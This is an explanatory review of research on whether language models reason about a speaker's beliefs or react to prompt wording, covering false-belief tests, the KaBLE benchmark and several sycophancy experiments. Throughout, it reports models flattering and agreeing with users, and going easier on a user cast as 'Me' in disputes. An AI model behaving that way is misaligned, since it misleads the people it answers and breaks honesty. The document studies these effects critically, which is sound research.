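# Whether language models reason about the speaker's perspective or respond to the wording of the prompt

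## Speakers, beliefs and the prompts that test them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that take in text and continue it. People often tell these programs what they or others believe, and when a belief is false, the reply can depend on whose it is. For example, if the user mistakenly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model may not confirm that the user believes this, even though the user has just said so, yet it may readily confirm that James does. This may be because the model keeps track of who is speaking, what that person believes and what reply the situation calls for, or because it responds to the pronouns, verbs and sentence forms that happen to differ between the two cases. Anyone who wants to predict how a model will treat a user whose phrasing hasn't been tested needs to know which explanation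 is right.

### How researchers question a model

A language model processes text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write a reply, it picks a token, adds it to the string and repeats. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, then train it further to behave like a helpful assistant. They don't program in a notion of a speaker or a belief, so if a model has one, it acquired it in training.

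The most natural way to test a model is to let it reply freely, much as it would in ordinary use, and have a person or a second program grade the reply. The grader then has to make judgement calls. Multiple choice avoids these because the prompt lists fixed answer options and the researcher counts which one the model picks. But a list such as Yes, No and Undeterminable has no place for "yes, you believe that, but it's wrong", which a sensible person might want to say. With either method, many current models can run in a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering.

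Researchers can also skip the reply and look at the probability of the next word. They cut the text off just before the word that matters and compare two candidates, usually by their log-odds, log p(A) − log p(B). If a model gives "box" a probability of 0.6 and "basket" 0.2, the log-odds are log 3, or about 1.1 in natural logarithms. Zero would mean the two words are equally likely, and a negative number would mean "basket" is more likely.

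Asking a model about language and reading its probabilities directly can give different results. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two methods. The prompted answers were worse, and they differed more from the direct measurements as the question moved away from plain next-word prediction. The study tested knowledge of language in models that are now several generations old, but the same caution applies to reasoning about speakers, since a model that fails when asked a question may still have the ability being tested.

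### The false-belief task

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and use these to predict or explain their behaviour. Psychologists usually test it with false beliefs, because when a person's belief matches the facts, a test-taker can answer correctly by reporting the facts and ignoring the person.

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, wrote stories of this kind for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. In one of them, Sean puts his book in a box and goes to the kitchen. While he is away, Anna moves the book to a basket. Sean comes back, and the text ends with "Sean thinks the book is in the". The right next word is "box", because Sean didn't see Anna move the book. In a twin story, Sean watches Anna move the book before he leaves, so the right word is "basket". The two stories have the same objects,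 people and places, and differ only in whether Sean saw the book being moved.

A model might score well by favouring whichever place the story mentioned first or last, so the researchers named each place twice and varied the order, which gave 192 passages from 12 basic stories. GPT-3 did lean towards the book's original place when the story named that place first, but its log-odds also shifted with what the character had seen. It preferred the correct place in 74.5% of passages, compared with 82.7% for people who passed the attention checks.

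A surface cue is a feature of the text that lets a model predict the expected answer without inferring anyone's mental state. Order of mention can be a surface cue, and so can verbs, which are harder to counterbalance.

"Know" is a factive verb. Both "James knows that the shop is shut" and "James doesn't know that the shop is shut" take it for granted that the shop is shut. Surviving negation in this way is the standard test. "Think" and "believe" are non-factive, so "James believes that the shop is shut" leaves open whether it is. But grammatical person can affect what a sentence with "know" takes for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) contrasts "Vader didn't know that Luke was alive", which takes for granted that Luke was alive, with a general's first-person remark that he doesn't know that Mullah Omar is alive, which doesn't take for granted that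 Omar is alive. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker explained the contrast by what a hearer can work out. If the general had been assuming that Omar was alive, he would have known it, and his sentence would be false. So a competent reader should sometimes draw different conclusions from "I" and from a name, even when the verb is the same.

Some linguists hold that non-factive verbs also weakly suggest that what follows them is false, so that "John thinks A" hints that A is not so. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, ran the same 192 passages through 41 open-weight models. On average, the models favoured the outdated location more when the ending used "thinks" than when it used wording such as "looks for the book in the". *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports the same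 effect even in stories where the character has seen the move and believes the truth. A model with this bias scores higher on false-belief stories without following the plot. But people show the bias too, about as strongly as the median of the 41 models, so sensitivity to the verb can't by itself show that a reader is not thinking about minds.

### "I believe" and "James believes"

Sean is a character in a story. The person typing the prompt is also someone with beliefs, and that person's beliefs arrive in a different grammatical form. Speaker perspective means who is speaking or holding a belief, and what that person knows, believes and wants, as distinct from what is true. The simplest test of it is a pair of prompts from the KaBLE benchmark, which Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, introduced:

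- "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?"
- "James believes that p. Does James believe that p?"

Here p stands for any statement, true or false, and the answer options are Yes, No and Undeterminable. The right answer is Yes in both cases, even when p is false, because the question is about the belief, which the prompt has just stated. A perspective effect is a change in the model's answer when a prompt presents the same belief as the speaker's own instead of another person's.

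Swapping "I" for "James" looks like the smallest edit one could make. It changes at least three things.

Replacing "I" with "James" changes the belief holder from the user to someone outside the conversation. This difference alone should make the "I" version easier, since the user is reporting their own belief, whereas James's belief is reported second-hand.

Switching a prompt from the first person to the third also changes its wording, since "I" becomes a name and "do" becomes "does". These forms appear in different contexts in the text that models learn from. People often say "I believe the shop is shut" as a cautious way of saying that the shop is shut, while "James believes the shop is shut" is more often a report about James.

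Replacing "James" with "I" also changes the kind of request. A question about what James believes is a comprehension exercise. But people rarely ask someone else what they themselves believe, so a listener who hears "I believe the capital is Sydney. Do I believe that?" could reasonably suspect that the speaker wants to know whether it's true. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, argue that models answer whether the claim is true when the question was whether the user believes it. They call this error task confusion, but the term doesn't explain the cause. A model might fact-check because it has inferred that this user wants a fact-check, or because sentences of this form usually come before a correction.

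Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or affirm the user where accuracy or good judgement would not, has the same problem. In factual sycophancy, a model endorses a claim it would otherwise reject because the user seems to believe it. Nguyen and Salim point out that failing the KaBLE question is a different fault, and in a sense the opposite one, because a sycophantic model gives in to the user, while a model that fails this question overrides the user's statement about what they believe. Both faults can still produce perspective effects. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that first-person opinions drew more sycophancy than third-person ones, and suggests that the model treats "I" as a direct appeal from the user and "they" as a detached report. That explanation may be right, but the pronoun and the appeal changed together, so the comparison can't show which of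 them caused the difference.

Some designs partly separate the effect of a stated belief from the effect of who states it. *BASIL* (2025) compares model responses when nobody states a belief, when a third party states one, and when the user does. The difference between the first two conditions measures how far the model treats any stated belief as evidence, which is often reasonable. The difference between the second and third measures any additional effect of the belief being the user's.

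In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) further divide the user's role into source of the claim and audience for the answer. They gave four frontier models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, multiple-choice questions along with a claim supporting a wrong option. The models followed a bare claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, but an apparently credible outside source influenced them far more than the user did. Telling the models that the user would see the answer, rather than only a private grader, made little difference. This counts against the idea that the models were trying to please an audience. However, the prompt in both conditions also said that only factual correctness would affect the score, which may have reduced any tendency to please and so weakens this evidence.

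### Two claims about the cause

According to the speaker account, perspective effects arise because the model represents the speaker's mental state and situation and uses that representation to answer. According to the wording account, the model is instead responding to the words, sentence forms and answer options that accompany a perspective.

The speaker and wording accounts make different claims about how the words of a prompt cause the model's answer. The answer depends on the words under either account, since a text prompt contains nothing else, so that dependence is not evidence for the wording account. If the speaker account is right, rephrasing a belief should not change the answer as long as the speaker and what the speaker wants stay the same, but changing who holds the belief should matter even when the wording barely changes. The wording account predicts the reverse. Both accounts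 predict a difference between prompts that vary only in "I" versus "James", so finding one favours neither.

Both accounts could also be partly true, for different models or for different prompts to the same model. There is also an intermediate position, the general-machinery account, in which models do track beliefs, but with machinery that is not specific to minds. For instance, a mechanism that tracks which object is in which container might also track which belief belongs to which person.

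### What would count as genuine theory of mind

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement over whether models have theory of mind to two different questions. Suppose a person sees an action A and infers a mental state M by a mental procedure f, while a model given the same action arrives at M′ by a procedure f′. The first question is whether M′ equals M, which tests whether the model matches human behaviour. The second is whether f′ is the same as f, which tests whether it matches the computation behind that behaviour.

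They compare this to multiplication. A program that looks up answers in a stored table gives the same results as someone who multiplies, for every product in the table. Whether it "can multiply" depends on whether the question is about its answers or how it gets them. An even stricter definition requires the shared computation to be a theory, meaning a model of how mental states produce actions that is run backwards to infer the state from the action. Psychologists haven't settled whether people work this way, so the human standard is itself partly unknown. Some think we simulate others with our own decision-making, or read mental states fairly directly off visible features.

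Passing a test doesn't prove that the subject has the ability being tested. Hu and colleagues imagine an engineer who hears that animals show self-recognition by touching a red dot on their forehead when they see it in a mirror. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects red. The robot passes, but this doesn't show that it recognises itself, or that the test is worthless for animals. Language models can be right for the wrong reasons in subtler ways. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model can correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen by relying only on where forks are usually kept.

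A model's failures can also be misleading. In one well-known story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and a character who can't see inside reads the label. When the bag was made transparent, models that had passed the original test still predicted that she would believe the label. People also do worse on such altered stories, though not nearly as badly as models. A reader may miss what transparency implies, or may take the prominent mention of a label as a hint that it matters, and neither mistake is a failure to understand minds. Similarly, a model could answer the "Do I believe that p?" question wrongly because it misread an odd request.

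Hu and colleagues want evaluations to test the computation behind a model's answers. That seems the right target for settling the dispute between the speaker account and the wording account, since both are claims about how a model produces its answers. For someone who only needs a chatbot to respond well to its users, it might be enough that the chatbot matches human behaviour across enough of the situations it will encounter.

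The speaker account doesn't require the computation to be human, though. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, offer a standard that fits it better: a model has a theory of mind if it has a coherent, abstract and consistent account of how mental states cause behaviour, whether or not people share that account. They asked GPT-4o whether a man would take fruit from a box beside him or cross the room to a basket, given what he liked and what he believed each held. They then posed a problem with the same structure about a choice between a film starting in 5 minutes and another starting in 90. GPT-4o's predictions looked fairly human within each setting, but its predictions for matching cases across the two settings correlated at only 0.48. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the beliefs and desires it had inferred from an action, it didn't reliably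 predict that same action. The model dates from May 2024 and newer ones may do better, but the method doesn't require human answers for comparison, and researchers can use it to test whether any model's account of a person's mental states stays consistent when the setting changes.

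## The perspective effects that have been measured

### False beliefs in KaBLE

The best-documented perspective effect comes from KaBLE, the benchmark that includes the question "Do I believe that p?". Suzgun and colleagues started from 1,000 seed sentences on ten subjects, including history, literature, mathematics and medicine. Half are facts that they checked against sources such as Britannica and NASA. The other half are false versions of those facts, each with a key detail changed. Each sentence goes into a question template for each of 13 tasks, which makes 13,000 questions. In some tasks the question is whether the sentence is true, and in others it is whether a person believes it. A few involve one person's knowledge of what another person knows, as in "James knows that Mary knows that p".

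When the prompt has stated a belief, only Yes counts as correct, so the accuracy figures don't distinguish contradiction (No) from caution (Undeterminable).

The 2024 version tested 15 models of the GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 generation. The models answered questions about false beliefs correctly 54.4% of the time when the belief was in the first person and about 80.7% of the time when it was in the third.

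In November 2025 the group published results for 24 models in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, comparing models released before GPT-4o (May 2024) with GPT-4o and later models. Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), gives the averages. The older models were 38.6% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, and the newer models were 34.3% less likely. The drop was smaller for third-person beliefs ("Mary believes that…"), at 15.5% for the older models and 1.6% for the newer ones.

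*Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the newer models were 95% accurate on false beliefs in the third person and 62.6% accurate on those in the first. Combined with the drops above, this means they scored around 95% or better on true beliefs, whoever held them. The models therefore had trouble only when a belief was both false and the user's own. Difficulty reading sentences with "I" in them doesn't explain this pattern, because it would also lower accuracy on the user's true beliefs. A complete inability to tell belief from fact doesn't explain it either, since the models would then do badly on other people's false beliefs too.

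Individual models varied widely around these averages. GPT-4o scored 98.2% on true first-person beliefs and 64.4% on false ones. DeepSeek R1, which always writes out its reasoning, dropped from over 90% to 14.4%. Random guessing among the three options would score 33%, so R1 consistently chose a wrong answer. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B got 94.2% of the same false beliefs right. All three models were released within about eight months of each other.

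R1's score alone can't show that reasoning makes the problem worse. In a Stanford University interview, *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, James Zou, the paper's senior author, says only that the reasoning models still had trouble distinguishing beliefs from facts. He also gives an example without answer options, in which someone tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe we use. Zou says the response includes a request for more context and an explanation that the 10% figure is a myth. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the effect isn't purely a product of the multiple-choice format.

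Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify* names older models, including o3-mini, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1, all from early 2025. The effect has persisted in at least some later models. Nguyen and Salim found a 28-point gap between true and false claims for "I believe" in ten open-weight models, some of them from 2026, though none of the ten is among the strongest current chatbots.

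According to Dolan, the researchers suggest that models have a habit of correcting people because training puts accuracy and helpfulness first. That would explain why a model corrects the user's false beliefs, but not why the same model doesn't correct Mary's.

Two variants of the KaBLE question give better evidence. In one, Suzgun and colleagues added a second sentence saying that another person, Mary, does not believe the claim. Accuracy on false beliefs went up. If models were only matching words, the added "does not believe" should have made them wrongly answer No more often. The second sentence may have helped by making the speaker's reason for asking clear, since it's natural to ask who believes what when two people disagree. But the new text also resembles a school comprehension exercise, and a model could have learned from many such exercises that the answer is in the text.

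In the other variant, the question became "Do I really believe that p?". Accuracy fell across the board, and for Llama 3.3 70B it fell from 94.2% to 63.6% on false beliefs. The speaker and the belief are the same in both versions, so adding "really" caused the drop of about 30 points. This seems to count against the speaker account, but "really" can also change what is being asked. Someone who asks "do I really believe that?" may be asking to have their conviction examined, in which case Undeterminable is a fairly sensible reply.

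### Statements, certainty and "the user"

KaBLE measures whether a model will report a belief. Other researchers measure how far the model goes along with it. The most careful factorial experiment of this kind comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, wrote 40 yes/no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. Reasonable people could disagree about each one. For every question they had a language model write ten matching assertions:

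- a plain statement;
- a belief, either "I believe that…" or "The user believes that…";
- a conviction, either "I am convinced that…" or "The user is convinced that…".

Each of these five forms had an affirmative and a negative version, which together with the original question made 11 variants and 440 prompts. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each prompt ten times, using 150 to 200 words per reply. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 then graded all the replies on five kinds of sycophancy: excessive agreement, flattery, avoidance of disagreement, alignment with the user's preferences and validation seeking. They scored each kind from 0 to 3, for a maximum total of 15. Total scores ranged from 0 to 11 with a median of 1, so most replies were not very sycophantic.

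The statistical model gives each condition a coefficient on the log-odds scale. If one condition's coefficient is higher than another's by d, the odds that a reply scores above any given mark are e^d times as high. The coefficients are adjusted for topic, language model, grader and reply length.

| Form of the prompt | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Question | −2.93 |
| Plain statement | −0.14 |
| Belief | 0.72 |
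| Conviction | 0.82 |
| "The user believes / is convinced" | 0.66 |
| "I believe / am convinced" | 0.88 |

Changing "the user" to "I" raises the coefficient by 0.22, which multiplies the odds of a higher score by about 1.25. Changing a plain statement to a belief multiplies the odds by about 2.4. Changing a belief to a conviction multiplies them by only 1.1, so most of the effect of certainty comes from mentioning a believer. The difference between questions and non-questions is much larger than any of these effects. Dubois and colleagues report it as 24 percentage points on the grading scale.

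Part of that last gap comes from how the graders scored the replies, since a person who asks a question has taken no position for the model to agree with excessively. The scoring doesn't explain the certainty result as easily. The AI Security Institute, in its summary, also called *Ask Don't Tell*, interprets that result as a sign that models infer how committed users are and agree more with those who are more committed. But a model would produce the same scores if it had only learned to agree more when a prompt contains "I am convinced" than when it contains "I believe."

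Read literally, the "I" and "the user" versions report the same person's belief, because the person typing is the user. On that reading, the 0.22 is an effect of wording. But a model might take "the user believes that…" to be a developer or some other third party describing a customer, and then the 0.22 is an effect of who is speaking. The experiment can't show which reading the models adopted.

The two graders also differed by 1.44 on the same log-odds scale, over six times the effect of "I". The analysis corrects for one grader being harsher overall, but not for a grader reacting to the prompt. A grader presumably has to see the user's message to judge excessive agreement, and it could mark the same reply as more sycophantic when it follows "I believe".

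The researchers also tried rewriting the prompts. When the model first restated "I believe" as "the user believes" and then answered, the coefficient fell from 1.42 to 1.19. A plain instruction not to be sycophantic lowered it more, to 0.73. Turning the assertion into a question worked best. When a separate model did the rewriting, so that the answering model never saw the original assertion, the coefficient fell from 1.13 to −0.55. When the answering model rewrote the prompt itself, the coefficient fell only to 0.16. The model was answering a question in both cases, but the odds of a more sycophantic reply were about twice as high when it could still see the user's assertion.

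The differences in sycophancy between models were larger than the effect of any pronoun. GPT-4o had a coefficient of 0.90, Sonnet 4.5 −0.24 and GPT-5 −0.66. Replies about hobbies and relationships were somewhat more sycophantic than replies about health.

### Judging an argument as its target or as a bystander

"First person" can also mean that the model plays the person who holds the belief. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Posters award a delta symbol to replies that change their view. The researchers built 3,016 pairs of replies from 2,262 posts, each pair containing one reply that had earned a delta and one that hadn't.

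Eight models judged each reply separately under two prompts. The first-person prompt told the model that it was the original poster and asked whether the reply had changed its view. The other told it that it was an impartial observer and asked it to predict whether the reply had changed the poster's view. Under the first-person prompt, the models agreed only slightly with the real outcomes. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5.

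All eight models called fewer replies persuasive as observers than as the poster. They missed more of the replies that had earned a delta and wrongly accepted fewer of those that hadn't. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed the most. Exactly half the replies had earned a delta, so its error rates imply that it called about 80% of replies persuasive as the poster and about 20% as an observer. GLM-4.7, which tended to reject replies in both roles, gave the same verdict in both for 90% of cases.

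People tend to make the opposite error, usually thinking that persuasive messages affect others more than themselves. Chen and colleagues connect the models' pattern to sycophancy, because a model in the poster's role faces the argument directly in the user's message and gives in, while a model in the observer's role is under less pressure. The two prompts are closely parallel, but they set slightly different tasks. A model asked whether an argument is convincing can assess the argument, but one asked to predict whether a stranger on the internet changed their mind has good reason to say no, because strangers on the internet seldom do. The researchers had chosen equal numbers of successes and failures, but the prompt didn't reveal this. However, replies that used logical argument dropped more in the observer's role (about 24 to 26 points) than replies without it (14 to 20 points), so uniform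 pessimism doesn't fully explain the change.

In the same data, the more often a poster had used words like "I" and "my", the more likely models were to judge that a reply had changed the poster's mind (odds ratio 1.16). Among the real posters, use of these pronouns was unrelated to whether they changed their minds (0.99). The models relied on the pronouns even more when they were observers. Perhaps they treat such a post as a personal opinion, which the poster might give up more easily than a claim about the world, but that inference would be wrong for these posters.

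### Narrators and disputes

In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 prompts about ambiguous situations, such as a supervisor who has turned cold or a date that ended without talk of another. Half were in the first person and half came from a detached narrator. In March 2025 the researchers gave the prompts to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash. The replies developed the narrator's own interpretation into a firmer story in 13 of 36 first-person cases (36%) and 7 of 36 third-person cases (19%). They replaced it with a different but equally confident interpretation in 3 first-person cases and 6 third-person cases.

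This evidence is weak because a gap of six replies out of 36 could easily be chance, and one author did all the coding. The two sets of prompts also differed in more than perspective. One first-person prompt ends with "Am I overthinking this?" and a third-person counterpart ends with "What might be going on?" Only the first suggests a hypothesis to the model.

Farzi, Dietz and Carton, in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, ran a much more tightly controlled test. They took arguments between Wikipedia editors that ended in a personal attack, changing only one editor's username, which they replaced with "Me" in the transcript and the answer options. They asked four fairly small models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4.1-mini) whether there had been an attack, who had made it and whose behaviour was more problematic, both with and without the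 attacking message. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the human annotators' label. For the question about problematic behaviour, which has no official answer, it gives the percentage that named the attacker.

| Question | Attack shown? | No "Me" | Attacker is "Me" | Someone else is "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose behaviour was more problematic? | Yes | 66.7 | 58.5 | 70.5 |
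| | No | 48.2 | 38.3 | 54.8 |
| Who made the attack? | Yes | 78.5 | 72.0 | 78.5 |
| | No | 46.3 | 40.0 | 48.5 |
| Was there an attack? | Yes | 75.8 | 75.0 | 76.3 |
| | No | 29.7 | 29.9 | 29.4 |

The models' judgments of blame differed by 12 points depending on whether the attacker was "Me" or someone else, and by 16.5 points when the models couldn't see the attack. Whether the attacker was "Me" hardly affected whether they noticed an attack. The models were more lenient towards "Me" even when they had correctly detected the attack, so the leniency doesn't come from missing the evidence.

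Models score higher in the last column, where an innocent party tells the story, but Farzi and colleagues found that most of this gain comes from the answer options. In a two-person argument, a model that avoids accusing "Me" can only accuse the attacker, which is the right answer. The gain over the neutral version was 13.1 points with two speakers and had disappeared with six. The attacker's column also needs caution, because the change to "Me" introduces two possible effects at once. A model may avoid blaming the person it is talking to, or it may avoid picking an odd label from a list of usernames.

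Again, the averages combine very different models. When the attack was in view, calling the attacker "Me" lowered the blame score by 19.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 18.2 for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 3.1 for Mistral-7B and 2.1 for GPT-4.1-mini. Mistral also blamed "Me" about a fifth of the time when "Me" was innocent.

Models don't always agree more with a narrator who sounds more confident. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute in which the narrator's closing question about whether they were in the wrong became the assertion "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four models moved from blaming nobody to blaming the narrator, the opposite of what sycophancy would predict. This is a single case, near the borderline between verdicts.

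Models seem to blame a narrator less when the prompt casts them as that narrator. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), where lower scores mean more blame for the narrator, GPT-4o averaged 2.72 as an outsider and 3.30 when told to imagine being the narrator. Llama 4 Maverick went from 2.71 to 3.83. As in the persuasion experiment, the model was playing a role, so the cause could differ from that of any effect of the user saying "I".

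### Why the effects seem to run in opposite directions

First-person wording makes models contest what the user has said in KaBLE, but makes them agree more in the sycophancy experiments. Dubois and colleagues found more agreement with debatable opinions, and *When Truth Is Overridden* reports that "I believe" raised agreement with wrong exam answers by 13.6% compared with "They believe" across seven models.

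GPT-4o was deferential in one test and argumentative in another, so the results can't be explained simply by differences between models. It failed to acknowledge about a third of users' false beliefs in KaBLE, and it was the most sycophantic of the three models in the AI Security Institute's experiment. Neither a general habit of siding with the user nor one of arguing with the user can explain both results. Siding with the user would produce the correct answer in KaBLE, which is always Yes, and arguing with the user would not produce sycophancy.

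The kind of claim may matter. KaBLE's false statements are clearly false, while Dubois and colleagues deliberately chose questions with no right answer, where a model can agree with the user without being wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, because the exam questions did have right answers. But they were harder than KaBLE's facts, and the models that answered them were small, so a user's opinion may have swayed models that were already unsure.

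The contradiction is also weaker because the experiments measure different things. A sycophancy score measures how far the model's verdict on p moves towards the user's. KaBLE measures whether the model reports that the user believes p, not whether the model's verdict moved. A model could be slightly more inclined to accept p because the user believes it, still conclude that p is false, and answer No to "Do I believe that p?" because it has taken this as a question about p. Both results would then come from the same tendency to treat "I believe that p" as raising the question of whether p is true. "James believes that p" would raise that question less, so the model could more easily report what James believes.

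This would also explain why first-person wording lowers accuracy in KaBLE only when the belief is false. When the belief is true, "is p true?" and "do I believe p?" have the same answer, so a model that confuses the two questions still answers correctly.

But this is what Nguyen and Salim call task confusion, and either account can explain it. Each account also has to explain more than the contrast between "I" and "James". The speaker account has to explain what changes about the speaker when "really" is added to the question, and why a narrator who professes innocence can attract blame. The wording account has to explain why adding a sentence about Mary's disbelief makes a model more likely to answer Yes. Both have to allow for differences between models as large as the one between Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1.

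## The case that models reason about the speaker

People who tell an assistant what they believe usually want something from it. Someone who types "I believe the capital of Australia is Sydney" probably wants to know whether that's right, and someone who types "I believe my sister owes me an apology" may well want support. Someone who types "James believes the capital of Australia is Sydney" is making neither request. In the strongest form of the speaker account, a model works out what the user is requesting and responds to that. Such a model could distinguish belief from fact perfectly and still answer differently for "I" and for "James".

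Under this inferred-request explanation, a user's perspective can lead the model either to correct the user or to agree. A user who states a false fact is probably asking for a check, so the model corrects the user and fails the KaBLE question. A user who states a debatable opinion about relationships, as in the AI Security Institute's experiment, is probably asking for agreement. The explanation also accounts for the effect of "really", which changes the request but not the speaker or the belief.

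That flexibility is also a weakness. Any reply can be explained if someone decides which request the model inferred after seeing the reply, so the account needs evidence of the inferred request that doesn't come from the reply.

### What a stated belief is worth as evidence

A simpler explanation leaves requests out. Other people's beliefs are evidence, so a listener should move a little towards whatever a speaker believes. Suppose a listener gives p a probability of 0.02 before anyone speaks. The speaker would say "I believe that p" with probability 0.9 if p were true and 0.3 if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the probability of p after the statement is

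(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.312 ≈ 0.06.

The statement triples the odds of p, but p remains very unlikely. A listener who weighs testimony this way should become slightly more confident in p without endorsing it, and has no reason to doubt that the speaker believes p.

Read literally, "The user believes that p" reports the same person's belief as the version with "I", so both likelihoods stay the same and the answer is still about 0.06. A model that weighs evidence should therefore respond the same way to both phrasings, but the AI Security Institute found slightly more sycophancy after "I". Results for "James" are harder to interpret because James might be better or worse informed than the user, though a listener who knows nothing about either of them should treat their beliefs alike.

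*BASIL* comes close to testing that last case. The models read that a person with a common first name believed in one outcome, then estimated probabilities, such as how likely a negotiation was to end a certain way. Replacing the name with "I" raised the log-odds of the favoured outcome by 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.62 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and 1.16 for the 1-billion-parameter version. An increase of 1.16 multiplies the odds by about 3.2, as much as the whole statement does in the worked example. The named person's belief had already shifted GPT-4o-mini's log-odds by 0.32, so most of that model's total shift did not depend on the belief being the user's.

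Evidence can explain the extra movement only if the models assume that users are better informed than strangers. It can't explain a gap between "I" and "the user" when both refer to the same person. To explain these differences, the speaker account has to rely on what the speaker wants.

### Whether models infer what the user wants

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe the person behind a prompt. For requests for personal advice and accounts of conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase, appearing in 12 to 16% of descriptions. For trivia questions, many of which included the user's own guess, "seeking confirmation" appeared in 15% of descriptions. This roughly fits the inferred-request explanation, in which models infer that users want support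 when they discuss personal matters and want their answers checked when they ask trivia questions.

The models also scored each user from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, such as whether the user wanted emotional support. The higher the emotional support score, the more validating the reply tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.62). But an emotional prompt could raise both without one causing the other, so the researchers tested for a causal effect by changing the internal activations of two Llama models. They averaged a model's activations over each prompt and found the direction v that best predicted a given assumption score. They then added a multiple of v to the activations while the model wrote its reply. Pushing towards "wants validation" or "wants emotional support" generally made replies more validating, and pushing towards "wants information" made them less so.

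Steering along a direction trained on sycophancy itself also changed the replies, but it lowered a standard measure of reply quality, sometimes by half or more. Steering by assumptions lowered it by about 10% at most. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the assumption comes before the sycophancy in the model's processing.

The steering experiments are the most direct evidence for the inferred-request explanation, because they changed something inside the model while keeping the prompt the same. However, Cheng and colleagues caution that v might capture features of language that accompany an assumption. People who want support tend to write emotionally, so a direction for "wants support" could be a direction for emotional writing. Steering towards "wants objectivity" also made replies more evasive, which fits the explanation badly because a user who wants objectivity should get a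 straighter answer. Steering had only weak, noisy effects on factual sycophancy, so the evidence is much better for requests for support than for requests for a check.

*Social Priors* (2026) repeats the correlation test on 300 requests for advice, using one model and four altered versions of it. The correlation between assuming that a user wants emotional support and validating that user was weaker here, at 0.31 in the original model and between 0.15 and 0.35 in three of the altered versions. In the fourth, labeled "antisocial", that correlation vanished, and validation correlated instead with the assumption that the user was right.

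A model that infers what users are requesting may infer the wrong thing. Cheng and colleagues showed people questions that hinted at a wish for reassurance. Participants chose reassurance or comfort 94% of the time when judging what the asker wanted from another person, but 58% of the time when imagining that they were asking an AI. A model that learned about requests from conversations between people would therefore validate its users too often. It would still be reasoning about the speaker, because the speaker account doesn't require the model's inferences to be correct.

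What a speaker wants also affects how far to trust them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested this against a formal model from psychology. In that model, a speaker who recommends something cares about a mixture of two rewards,

R = λ × (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's reward),

where λ is 1 for a pure altruist and 0 for someone purely selfish. Speakers tend to say whatever will lead the listener to an action with a high R. The listener reasons backwards from the recommendation to the quality of the product, so praise from a stranger on a large commission should count for less than the same praise from a friend with nothing to gain.

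The researchers combined four relationships with four payments to make 16 speakers, and asked how good each recommended option was likely to be. Ratings from the four large models without a built-in reasoning mode, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correlated with people's ratings at 0.92 to 0.94. In a separate guessing game, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their guesses further towards another player's number when they had secretly seen it than when the player had offered it as advice. They also moved their guesses further when the players shared rewards than when the players competed.

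These results favour the speaker account, but the models might come close to the same 16 ratings with a crude rule of trusting people more if they are close to the listener and less if someone is paying them. The models also rated all 16 speakers in one conversation, which made it obvious what was changing. Models with a built-in reasoning mode matched people less well, at 0.86 for o1 and 0.64 for DeepSeek R1. When Wu and colleagues replaced the invented scenarios with 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, the three retested models' ratings barely followed the formal model, with correlations below 0.2. A reminder to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the best of these correlations to only 0.31. Models of that generation could take motives into account when a prompt spelled them out, but they seldom did so with ordinary text.

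### The same message from different sources

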